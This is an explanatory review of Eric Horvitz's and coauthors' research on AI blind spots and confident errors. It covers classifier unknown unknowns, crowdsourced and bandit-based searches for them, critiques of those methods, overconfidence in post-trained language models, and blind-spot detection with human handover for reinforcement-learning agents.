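# Eric Horvitz's research on AI blind spots, unknown unknowns and failure analysis

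## Confident errors and Horvitz's open-world problem, 2008 to 2016

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). His honours include the Feigenbaum Prize and the Allen Newell Award, according to the biography in ACM's *AI, People, and the Open World with Eric Horvitz*. Part of his research concerns how AI systems perform outside the laboratory. With various coauthors, he has studied failures in which a system gives a wrong answer without any warning in its output to the people who rely on it.

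The simplest system that can fail in this way is a classifier, a program that assigns each case, such as an image, a web page or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers build it from training data, which are cases that people have already labelled with the right class. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match those labels. The properties of a case that the program can use, such as an animal's colour or the words on a page, are called features. Most classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A high score doesn't guarantee a right answer, and once the program is in use, only an outside source can check, such as a radiologist who rereads the scan or a paid worker who opens the web page. Researchers call this source an oracle and treat its answers as true,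 but each answer takes time or money to obtain.

A model can make confident errors when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which Horvitz coauthored, illustrates this with an invented example in which every dog in the training images is black and every cat is white or brown. The features include nose shape, whiskers and eye shape, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may come to rely only on colour. It then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence, because the dog's colour is typical of the cats in the training images. Testing the model on more images from the same collection would not expose the fault, because colour gives the right answer for all of them. According to the paper, real mismatches of this sort can come from bias in how people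 collected the data, differences of time or place, or a subtle shift in the definition of the task.

The white dog is an unknown unknown, an error the model makes with high confidence, so its confidence score gives no warning. An error made with low confidence is a known unknown. Lakkaraju and colleagues took both definitions from *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, which appeared as a workshop paper in 2011 and in a further version in 2015. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold for high confidence.

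The distinction matters because confidence often determines which answers a person checks. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a setup in which a person verifies a photo if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody looks if the model is sure. The usual methods of active learning, which pick the most informative cases for people to label, have the same gap because most of them pick the cases with the least certain answers. Attenberg and colleagues remark that these strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look" when the goal is to find unknown unknowns.

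A single confident error, though, does not show that a model's confidence score is faulty. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about ten of every 100 answers it gives at confidence 0.9 should be wrong. Each of those errors is an unknown unknown if the threshold for high confidence is 0.9 or lower. Sixty errors among 100 similar cases at that confidence would reveal a blind spot, a region of similar cases in which the system errs systematically without detecting it. If each answer failed independently one time in ten, the number of errors would have a standard deviation of 3, and 60 errors would be almost seventeen standard deviations above the expected ten.

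A model can be well calibrated overall and still have a blind spot. Suppose it classifies 1,000 images with confidence 0.9 and gets 100 wrong, as the score predicts. If 100 of the images show white dogs and the model gets 60 of those wrong, it makes only 40 errors on the other 900. Its accuracy is then 40% on white dogs and almost 96% on everything else, but 90% overall. A model may also overstate its confidence everywhere, and its errors could then be mistaken for a blind spot. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) accordingly lists a realistic confidence score among the assumptions behind the search for unknown unknowns.

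### From incompleteness to safety

Horvitz had described the underlying problem much more broadly eight years before the white dog example. His background was in reasoning under uncertainty, and AAAI's announcement of his 2008 presidential address mentioned his research on decision making with limited and varying computational resources. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) spoke of agents that must prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". Sensors miss things, there is never time to work out every consequence, and the categories a system uses to describe the world leave part of it out. In his account, this incompleteness arises whenever a relatively simple reasoner has to act in a complex and changing environment.

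The phrase "open world" already had a narrower use in logic. A program that makes the closed-world assumption treats whatever is missing from its database as false, so if a timetable doesn't list a flight, the program concludes that the flight doesn't exist. Under the open-world assumption, a statement can be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. Horvitz extended the term beyond the truth of single statements to any system with some way to represent and handle the gaps in its own representations and inferences. He also used it more literally for the world outside the laboratory, where AI has to deal with realistic streams of problems and with people and organisations. His later papers on errors mostly concern the open world in this literal sense.

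The abstract of the address gives a reason to expect confident errors but no method for finding them. If incompleteness is inescapable, better engineering can make surprises rarer but cannot eliminate them, so a system needs some way to cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

By 2015, prominent people, mostly from outside computer science, were warning that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to investigate a possible loss of control over AI even if they judged the risk very small and distant. But they urged the field to concentrate on five nearer-term problems: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that carry out instructions too literally, control shared between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and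 wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz discuss unknown unknowns, though the article does not use that term, under the heading of bugs, where they ask how a system built by machine learning can behave well when it meets surprising or confusing inputs. They suggest a self-monitoring design, in which a second process watches the system's actions, checks them against the designer's core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm. They add, in discussing literal-minded systems, that AI must know when to stop and "ask for directions".

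Neither proposal obviously helps with the white dog. A system that asks for directions when its confidence is low would not ask here, because its confidence is high, and a monitor would catch the error only if it used a feature the model ignores, such as the shape of the nose. Shared control has the same difficulty, because a confident error gives no cue for a handover. Dietterich and Horvitz point to airline accidents in which pilots took over from the autopilot without clearly understanding the situation, and they hope that AI can anticipate when a person will have to step in.

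Horvitz did use the term "unknown unknowns" a year later, in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) discussed "safety and robustness in the open world", with self-driving vehicles, surgical assistants and weapons among its examples. Horvitz wrote that harmful behaviour could result from attacks on a system's components or from problems with actions that the system does not consider, and he mentioned fears that systems might alter their own machinery. His remedies included mathematical verification, fail-safe design borrowed from other branches of engineering, and methods from control theory that can keep the probability of failure below a chosen level. He noted that this last guarantee holds only as long as the assumptions about the world hold, which they may not in unforeseen situations. He therefore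 listed separately the research on systems that can respond to unknown unknowns, and explained in a footnote that a system from the laboratory can meet unmodelled situations in the open world because its perceptions and understanding are incomplete.

In his testimony, Horvitz also connected the problem with fairness. He told the senators that bias can enter through poorly understood limits on how people collect data, outdated data, and using a system on populations unlike those in its training data. His example was predictive models that advise judges on bail. These causes are close to the ones Lakkaraju and colleagues give for the white dog, though Horvitz did not connect them to confidence scores.

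### Two meanings of "unknown unknowns"

In the footnote, "unknown unknowns" means things in the world that a system's model lacks, while Attenberg and colleagues use the term for errors made with high confidence. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the printed version of Dietterich's AAAI presidential address, develops the sense that Horvitz used before the Senate. Dietterich defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, as a diagnostic program does when it weighs the probability of a disease. He defines unknown unknowns as whatever the system's models do not capture.

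Dietterich argues that no amount of effort would produce a complete model. Nobody can list every precondition of an action (a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but also no potato in the tailpipe), and nobody can list every consequence. A complete model would not even be desirable, because of a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

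A model of everything would be so complex that its developers could never gather enough data to train it.

His group ran into the problem with a classifier for stream insects, which biologists count to monitor the health of fresh water. The program sorted images into 54 taxonomic groups and did well on a separate test set. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program had to put each of these into one of its 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting images that the program classified with low confidence. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, this method rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects. In a test on letters of the alphabet, with A and B as the familiar classes, a separate detector of unusual inputs did better than a confidence-based method. But to miss fewer than 5% of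 the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones.

The two definitions classify some errors differently. In the insect example, a twig that the program labels as a stonefly with low confidence is an unknown unknown for Dietterich, because the model doesn't include twigs, but a known unknown for Attenberg and colleagues. Conversely, the ten errors expected among 100 answers at confidence 0.9 can all be unknown unknowns under Attenberg's definition, even though the model covers every case involved. The white dog is an unknown unknown under both definitions. Lakkaraju and colleagues adopted the definition by confidence, which is more practical because errors of this kind can be counted with a confidence score and an oracle, while the things a model leaves out can't be counted.

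### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues started from a commercial problem. Advertisers do not want their ads next to hate speech, so a firm builds a classifier to flag pages that contain it. If the classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the firm will usually not find out. Random checks are impractical because fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, inspectors would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one that it missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

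The researchers instead set up a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which workers submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error, and trusted human judges decided the correct labels. At first, players waited minutes or hours for a verdict and could not tell whether they were playing well, so the researchers let them see the classifier's answer at once. Players then mainly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some also submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the game into separate tasks for the two types of error. Finally, they tied the reward to the classifier's confidence. An error near 100% confidence earned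 the full 50 cents, an error at 75% earned less, and a page labelled correctly but with low confidence earned a small bonus.

For comparison, they drew a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, the standard procedure in quality control, and had people inspect it.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the sample | Errors among pages from players |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
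| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Players saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the right-hand column leaves out pages they tried and dropped. The severity of the errors is a more useful comparison. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample were close to the boundary between the classes.

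Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether the players' errors were isolated or followed patterns. They trained a new model on these errors alone to distinguish the offensive pages that the classifier had passed from the harmless ones that it had flagged. The model was highly accurate, which would not have been possible if the errors were isolated. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the players' errors, so the two methods were finding errors in different regions of the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite this work to support their assumption that unknown unknowns from biased data cluster together. However, nobody counted how many similar pages the classifier had handled correctly, a figure needed for the calibration argument, so the size and error rate of each blind spot remain unknown.

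The 2011 paper also left open how to repair a model once its errors were found. It warns that training a model on large numbers of its worst mistakes can ruin it, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data.

The game depends on people who can think of what is missing. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that machines implicitly assume a "closed world" consisting of the data at hand, and that people are much better at thinking of examples outside it. By then he was applying the idea to misconduct in financial institutions, with teams of analysts who devised cases that a detector might miss. But players search where they think to look, and their successes do not show which regions they never tried. Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to choose where to look, within a fixed set of cases that the model has already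 labelled with high confidence.

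## Searching a classifier for its confident errors, from 2017

Many organisations use classifiers that somebody else built and cannot inspect the program or its training data. They see only an answer and a confidence score for each case. Courts that use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for sentencing, are in this position. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Stanford University, during an internship at Microsoft Research, worked with Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Horvitz to design a way for such users to find a classifier's confident errors. Their paper appeared at AAAI's 2017 conference.

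The user first chooses a critical class, the answer that does the most harm when it is wrong. For an advertiser's hate-speech filter, this would be "harmless". The search then covers only the cases that the model has put in this class with confidence above the user's threshold. An oracle can check a limited number of these cases, the query budget. Each query has a utility:

utility = (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right) − γ × cost of the query

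The cost and γ, a weight the user chooses, both lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2 and a cost of 1, finding an error adds 0.8 to the utility and checking a correct answer subtracts 0.2. The task is to pick the sequence of queries with the highest total utility.

The method can beat random checking only if two assumptions hold. Errors from biased training data must cluster, as the white dogs do, and the available features must be able to tell these clusters apart, even though the model failed to use them. If colour were the only recorded feature, a search could not separate white dogs from white cats. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features no learning algorithm would do better than a blind search.

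### Sorting the cases into groups

The first stage sorts the cases into groups. A standard data-mining algorithm lists patterns that are common among them, where a pattern is a combination of conditions on features, such as "white, and no whiskers". The method selects patterns that together cover every case, and it judges each pattern by five quantities:

- g₁, the distance between the features of the pattern's cases and their average
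- g₂, the distance between those features and the averages of the other patterns
- g₃, the distance between the cases' confidence scores and their average
- g₄, the distance between those scores and the average scores of the other patterns
- g₅, the number of conditions in the pattern

The best selection has the lowest total of

λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

where the λs are adjustable weights. The formula favours groups that are uniform inside, different from one another and easy to describe. Confidence scores enter it because two cases with similar features and similar scores probably went through the same logic in the model. If one is an error, the other is likely to be an error too.

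Finding the best selection is a form of the weighted set cover problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact algorithm. The method therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most new cases relative to its weight until every case is covered. For N cases, the standard guarantee is that the selection's total weight is at most ln N times the lowest possible, or about seven times for 1,000 cases. That guarantee assumes positive weights, but the weights here may not be positive because two of their terms are subtracted.

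### Choosing where to look next

The groups have readable descriptions, but nobody yet knows which of them contain errors. The second stage treats the search for those errors as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Here each group is a machine and each query is a play.

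The algorithm queries one random case from every group and then gives each group a score:

score = average utility so far + √(2 ln n ÷ nᵢ)

In this formula, nᵢ is the number of queries made in the group and n is the number made in all groups. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when a group has had few queries. The next query goes to a random unchecked case in the group with the highest score.

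Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a machine's payout rate stays the same. In this search, every query removes a case from its group, so the rate of errors among the remaining cases changes. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight:

weight of a result = cases left in the group now ÷ cases left just after that result

Both the average and the counts n and nᵢ use these weights. An earlier algorithm, discounted UCB, also gives old results less weight, but the user has to choose how quickly that weight falls. Lakkaraju and colleagues' rule instead calculates the weights from the size of the group.

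Suppose that queries cost nothing. Group A has 10 cases, and three queries there have found two errors and then a correct answer. Group B has 40 cases, and two queries there have found an error and then a correct answer. The results in A have weights of 7/9, 7/8 and 1, which add up to 2.65. The two errors account for 1.65 of that, so the weighted average is 0.62. The results in B have weights of 38/39 and 1.

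| Group | Weighted average | Uncertainty bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.623 | 1.075 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.494 | 1.246 | 1.74 |

The next query goes to B, although A has the higher error rate, because B has only two results to A's three and its rate is therefore less certain. The search then returns to A whatever the oracle finds, because A's score rises to 1.76, while B's becomes 1.75 after an error and 1.41 after a correct answer.

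### Tests on biased classifiers

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets.

| Data | Critical class | Mismatch between training and test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 snippets of film reviews | positive | the researchers removed some kinds of negative snippet from the training data |
| 10,000 subjective or objective snippets about films | objective | the researchers removed snippets in the same way |
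| 50,000 Amazon reviews | positive | training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 images of cats and dogs | cat | the researchers kept only black dogs and cats that were not black |

They set the threshold at 0.65 and let the oracle check 20% of the cases in the search. To see whether the grouping worked, they measured the entropy of the errors across groups, which is 0 when all the errors fall in one group and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over eight. The entropy was 32–37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. It was also lower than in groups from k-means, a common clustering method, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both.

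The researchers compared bandit algorithms by their regret, the gap between the utility an algorithm collects and the utility an ideal search would collect by always querying the most rewarding group. Their algorithm had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better with one of its three settings. The two stages together had less regret on all four datasets than random checks, a search of the least confident answers, or a search for cases unlike the training data. The last search had the advantage of access to the training data.

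Three of the image groups contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. The search soon chose white cats less often; the model had seen them in training. It kept choosing brown dogs and eventually selected every chihuahua. A designer could use such group descriptions to switch the model off for a kind of case it handles badly.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers trained all the classifiers themselves, and in three of the four datasets they created the bias by removing a whole kind of case from the training data, which tends to produce the clustered errors that the method assumes. In the fourth dataset, the Amazon reviews, the mismatch did not come from deleting data, and the custom discount gave no advantage over the best existing one.

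### Which errors are worth finding

The utility formula gives every error the same credit, regardless of what the search has already found. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, identify three weaknesses in this. An error almost identical to earlier finds counts as much as the first error from an undiscovered blind spot. Five errors from one corner of a blind spot count as much as five that show its full extent. An error on a rare, unusual case counts as much as one in a region where many cases fall, even though the latter could do far more damage.

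The bandit makes the problem worse, because its reward favors staying in a group once it finds many errors there. Most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit search found among Bansal and Weld's cat and dog images were tabby cats near a cage. Lakkaraju and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. In their conclusion, they suggested letting further examples of an error lose value after enough have been found, for instance once the engineers know about the problem, but they did not build this into the method.

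Bansal and Weld replace the count of errors with a measure of coverage:

utility = sum over all cases x of [confidence in x × similarity of x to the nearest error found]

Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two cases grows. Suppose there are two blind spots of 30 cases each, with a similarity of 0.8 between cases in the same blind spot and 0 between cases in different ones. Without the confidence weights, the first error found adds 24.2 to the utility, made up of 1 for itself and 0.8 for each of the other 29 cases in its blind spot. A second error from the same blind spot adds only 0.2, while the first error from the other blind spot adds another 24.2. The 2017 formula, without costs, would add 1 for each error.

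There is also no known efficient algorithm for maximising this measure, but a greedy search is reasonable because the measure has diminishing returns. Bansal and Weld's version estimates how likely each case is to be an error, at first from the model's confidence and later from the results in its cluster, and then queries the case with the highest expected gain. As a practical upper bound, they also calculated what a greedy search would achieve if it were given the location of every error.

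| Dataset | Gain in coverage over the 2017 bandit | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective snippets | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The average share of the upper bound is 60.9%. As Bansal and Weld point out, the comparison favours the new method because the bandit was designed for a different goal. They also had to rebuild the datasets and biases from the description in the 2017 paper because its code and data were not available. In their version of the image test, for example, the training data had no black cats.

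Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette raise a more basic objection in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. With the threshold at 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated model gets 35% of the cases at that confidence wrong. Suppose such a model has one group of cases at confidence 0.65 and another at 0.95. The bandit will settle on the first group, where it finds seven times as many errors per query, and will report them as unknown unknowns. But these errors occur at the rate the confidence scores imply, so the user learns nothing about where the model is overconfident.

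Maurer and Bennette's search gives a reward of log(1/(1 − c)) for an error at confidence c, which is about 1 at 0.65 and 3 at 0.95. It subtracts a penalty if the errors found are far from most other cases. To compare methods, they divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores. If 100 queries at confidence 0.9 turn up 30 errors, when 10 are expected, the ratio is 3.

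All the methods had similar ratios on the two sets of film snippets, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold. The new search typically did best on the Amazon reviews and the images, where the models were most overconfident at higher scores. Its median ratio on the images was 1.6 times that of the 2017 bandit and 1.2 times that of the coverage method.

Maurer and Bennette also tested the coverage method on its own measure, using the four datasets Bansal and Weld had released. Simply querying the least confident answers above the threshold gave better coverage than the method did on all four, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the coverage formula, which gives high scores for errors near confidently classified cases even if the errors themselves barely pass the threshold, and such errors are easier to find.

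### Confident errors in language models

The 2017 method was built for programs that choose from a fixed set of classes. A language model writes its answer in pieces and assigns each one a probability, and these probabilities can be averaged to give a confidence score. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated such scores for five open models on 22,267 factual questions. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

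| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers wrong, before | Share wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Maurer and Bennette's objection does not apply to the post-trained models. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong, and all five models got at least twice that share wrong. However, the error counts rose partly because post-training also made the models give more answers with high confidence.

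These models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, on 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. The models had to state their confidence, which Sánchez reports was the same whether they were right or wrong. The test is small, and several of the paper's conclusions depend on the grading method.

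The assumption that errors cluster still seems sound. On one of the two question sets, Huang and colleagues found that confident errors peaked for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Anyone can look up page views, so they are also an available feature that helps to locate the errors.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence from a search with a limited budget. The method generates questions from Wikipedia paragraphs and, where a model fails, moves on to paragraphs with a similar meaning. In a comparison on four models, the error rate climbed as the search went on, but barely rose when the researchers chose paragraphs at random. They counted all errors, not just confident ones, so the result does not show that confident errors cluster as strongly.

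Using confidence scores to group cases is less well supported. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. A high answer probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. A threshold chosen in one mode could therefore select the wrong cases in the other.

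A user also cannot replace the oracle by asking the model again. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the post-trained models repeated the wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones did, though they made far fewer errors of other kinds.

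A different model may be more useful as a check. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues built an error detector that reads the internal states of both the model under test and a second model. In every comparison they made, it caught repeated errors better than a detector that reads only the first model. But training it requires labelled answers, and it needs access to the first model's internal states, which the users Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind do not have.

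## Blind spots in agents trained in simulation, from 2018

A classifier handles each case separately, but a driverless car makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects what the car meets next. Researchers call such a system an agent. A state is the agent's representation of its situation at one moment, using features such as its speed, its lane and the size of nearby vehicles. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. Because errors on a real road can kill people, developers often run this training in a simulator.

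Ramya Ramakrishnan, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work on *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with four coauthors, including Kamar and Horvitz. The paper considers a driving simulator that has no ambulances. A car trained in this simulator has no feature that marks an emergency vehicle, so an ambulance and a large white car produce the same state. When an ambulance comes up behind it on a real road, the car confidently drives on instead of pulling over. More training in the simulator would not help, because a policy gives one action per state, and the right action here depends on whether the vehicle is an ambulance, which the agent can't tell.

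The researchers therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a second model to predict where the policy would fail, so that the agent could ask for help there.

### What counts as a blind spot

In their definition, a state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. In symbols, a state s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that the agent perceives as s

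Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and A is the oracle's verdict on that action, 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable. The definition sets no minimum error rate, so the state that an ambulance shares with a white car is a blind spot even if nearly every vehicle that produces it is an ordinary car.

One unacceptable verdict therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state may still be one even if every verdict so far has been acceptable. Suppose an ambulance is present on 5% of the agent's visits to this state. The chance that ten visits in a row produce only acceptable verdicts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 visits to bring that chance below 5%, and more if ambulances are rarer.

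### From reports to requests for help

The method starts with feedback from an oracle that sees the real situation in full. With corrections, the agent acts while the oracle watches and interrupts any unacceptable action. With demonstrations, the oracle acts, and the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. Demonstrations usually take less effort to collect because nobody has to monitor the agent, but they are harder to interpret. For example, a driver may change lanes where the agent would have stayed in its lane, and both choices may be acceptable. The researchers also tried reviewed demonstrations, in which the oracle looks at each mismatch and judges whether the agent's choice was acceptable.

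Each state now has a list of labels that may conflict. To resolve the conflicts, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often observers make mistakes. A majority vote would work poorly because, as Matheson (2019) points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, it would call a state safe if the agent acted correctly there nine times out of ten. The algorithm takes each state's share of unacceptable labels as a first guess at whether the state is a blind spot. From these guesses, it estimates what proportion of all states are blind spots and how often safe states and blind spots receive each label. It then uses the estimates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

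Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots and that a blind spot draws an unacceptable label on 5% of visits. For a state with ten safe labels and no others, the probability of a blind spot is

(0.10 × 0.95¹⁰) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.90) = 0.06

The ten safe labels lowered the probability only from 10% to 6%. With corrections, a single unacceptable label would raise it to 100%, because a safe state can never receive one. Unreviewed demonstrations can give safe states unacceptable labels, so the algorithm also has to estimate how often safe states produce mismatches.

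To extend these results to states that the oracle never saw, the researchers trained a classifier to predict blind spots from the agent's features. As with the 2017 search for confident errors, this can work only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives, such as the large size of most ambulances. Blind spots are also rare. If they made up 2% of states, a classifier that labeled every state safe would be 98% accurate. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples in the training data until the two classes were equal.

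A classifier trained on such data predicts too many blind spots. To correct for this, the researchers held back 30% of the original data and chose a threshold at which the share of held-back states flagged matched the estimated share of blind spots. In use, the agent follows its own policy except in flagged states, where it asks the oracle what to do.

### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two video games. One version of each game served as the simulator and an altered version as the real world. No people took part; the oracle was a program that had learned the altered game with every feature visible. The strict oracle accepted only the best action, while the lenient one also accepted actions that were not much worse.

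In their version of FlappyBird, a bird has to pass through gaps between pipes, and the simulator rewards it for flying high on the way. In the altered game, some pipes are copper, but the agent cannot see what a pipe is made of. Low copper pipes cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them close to the ground, and it loses 100 points for flying high there.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward, lenient oracle | Share of steps asked | Reward, strict oracle | Share of steps asked |
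|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% | −319 | 0% |
| After reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% | −151 | 25% |
| After unreviewed demonstrations | −186 | 23% | −198 | 20% |
| After corrections | −125 | 14% | −147 | 21% |
| Always | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent asked at only 14% of steps, and the corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, but the agent still lost far more points than it won.

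Reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help at all, even though their labels are more accurate than those of unreviewed ones. In the demonstrations, the bird stays low as it approaches a copper pipe. The agent would climb early in the approach, and a lenient oracle reviewing this accepts it because the bird is not yet in danger, so these early states are labeled safe. In the test, the agent therefore climbs without asking the oracle and reaches heights that no demonstration covered. The classifier has no data on these heights and raises no alarm. Without the review, the early mismatches between the agent and the demonstrations remain as false alarms, which make the agent ask while it is still low, and the oracle keeps it low.

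Results with the strict oracle support this explanation. The strict oracle rejects any departure from the best action, so a review leaves the early warnings in place, and with reviewed demonstrations the agent did much better than one that never asks. But the explanation only accounts for an agent doing about as badly as one that never asks, not for the further 57 points. The researchers also give no margins of error for these rewards.

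In the other game, Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and the altered version adds bad fruit that looks the same to the agent. For this game, the researchers also measured how well the classifier found blind spots, using the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier flags every blind spot and nothing else, and falls with misses and false alarms. With a lenient oracle, the score on unvisited states was 0.52 after corrections, 0.27 after unreviewed demonstrations and 0.15 after reviewed ones. It reached 0.70 when the oracle judged the agent's action in states chosen at random, but a human supervisor could hardly work that way. Despite that method's low F1 score, the agent trained on unreviewed demonstrations earned good rewards, because the classifier's many false alarms kept it well away from bad fruit.

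### When the human has blind spots too

Human drivers may not always be right, so *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the always-correct oracle with a person who has blind spots of their own. Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research joined the team for this paper. In its driving example, the agent has practised among cars and trucks but has never encountered an ambulance. The human knows what to do about ambulances but is uncomfortable near trucks, so they give demonstrations only on roads without large vehicles.

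The cause of the agent's errors is also slightly different. In the 2018 work, the agent had no feature that could reveal an ambulance. Here it has one, but its policy ignores it because the feature never mattered in simulation. The method has to find such features without being misled by harmless differences, such as trees of a different colour. It first trains a simple model to predict the human's actions and keeps the features that the model uses. It then drops any that add nothing to the prediction beyond what the agent's own features provide, which leaves the features that the human responds to and the agent ignores.

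The agent and the human then each need a set of labels, although no reward or oracle is available in the real world:

- In simulation, the method treats the agent as always right. It labels a state a human blind spot if the action it predicts for the human is much worse than the agent's.
- In the demonstrations, a mismatch counts against the agent if one of the missing features is present, such as a nearby ambulance. Otherwise the method puts the mismatch down to human error.

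Simulated data is plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so the raw counts would exaggerate the human's blind spots. The method corrects for this by assuming that the real world contains states where only the agent fails (a share a), states where only the human fails (h) and states where neither does (n):

h ÷ (h + n) = share of human blind spots in simulation

a ÷ (a + n) = share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations

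a + h + n = 1

If the two measured shares were one third and one half, for instance, the human would fail in 20% of real states, the agent would fail in 40%, and neither would fail in the remaining 40%. The researchers resampled the data to match these proportions and trained one classifier for the agent's blind spots and another for the human's. At each step, the agent acts if its predicted risk is no higher than the human's, and otherwise the human takes over.

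Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 discussion of shared control lacked a cue for handover that did not depend on the agent's own confidence, and this provides one. It offers no good choice when the human and the agent are both likely to fail, as they might with an ambulance among trucks. The equations do not account for such states, a limit that Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge.

The tests again used simulated worlds, and the "human" was a second trained program. In Catcher, the agent had practised on red and blue fruit of one size, while the human had seen only blue fruit, large and small, so large blue fruit was a blind spot for the agent and small red fruit for the human. The other test used a three-lane motorway described by 27 features each for cars, trucks and ambulances, five for the agent's lane and 20 for irrelevant trees. In both tests, the handover rule earned much more reward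 than either party alone and almost as much as the best possible handover, which the researchers found by training directly in the real-world version.

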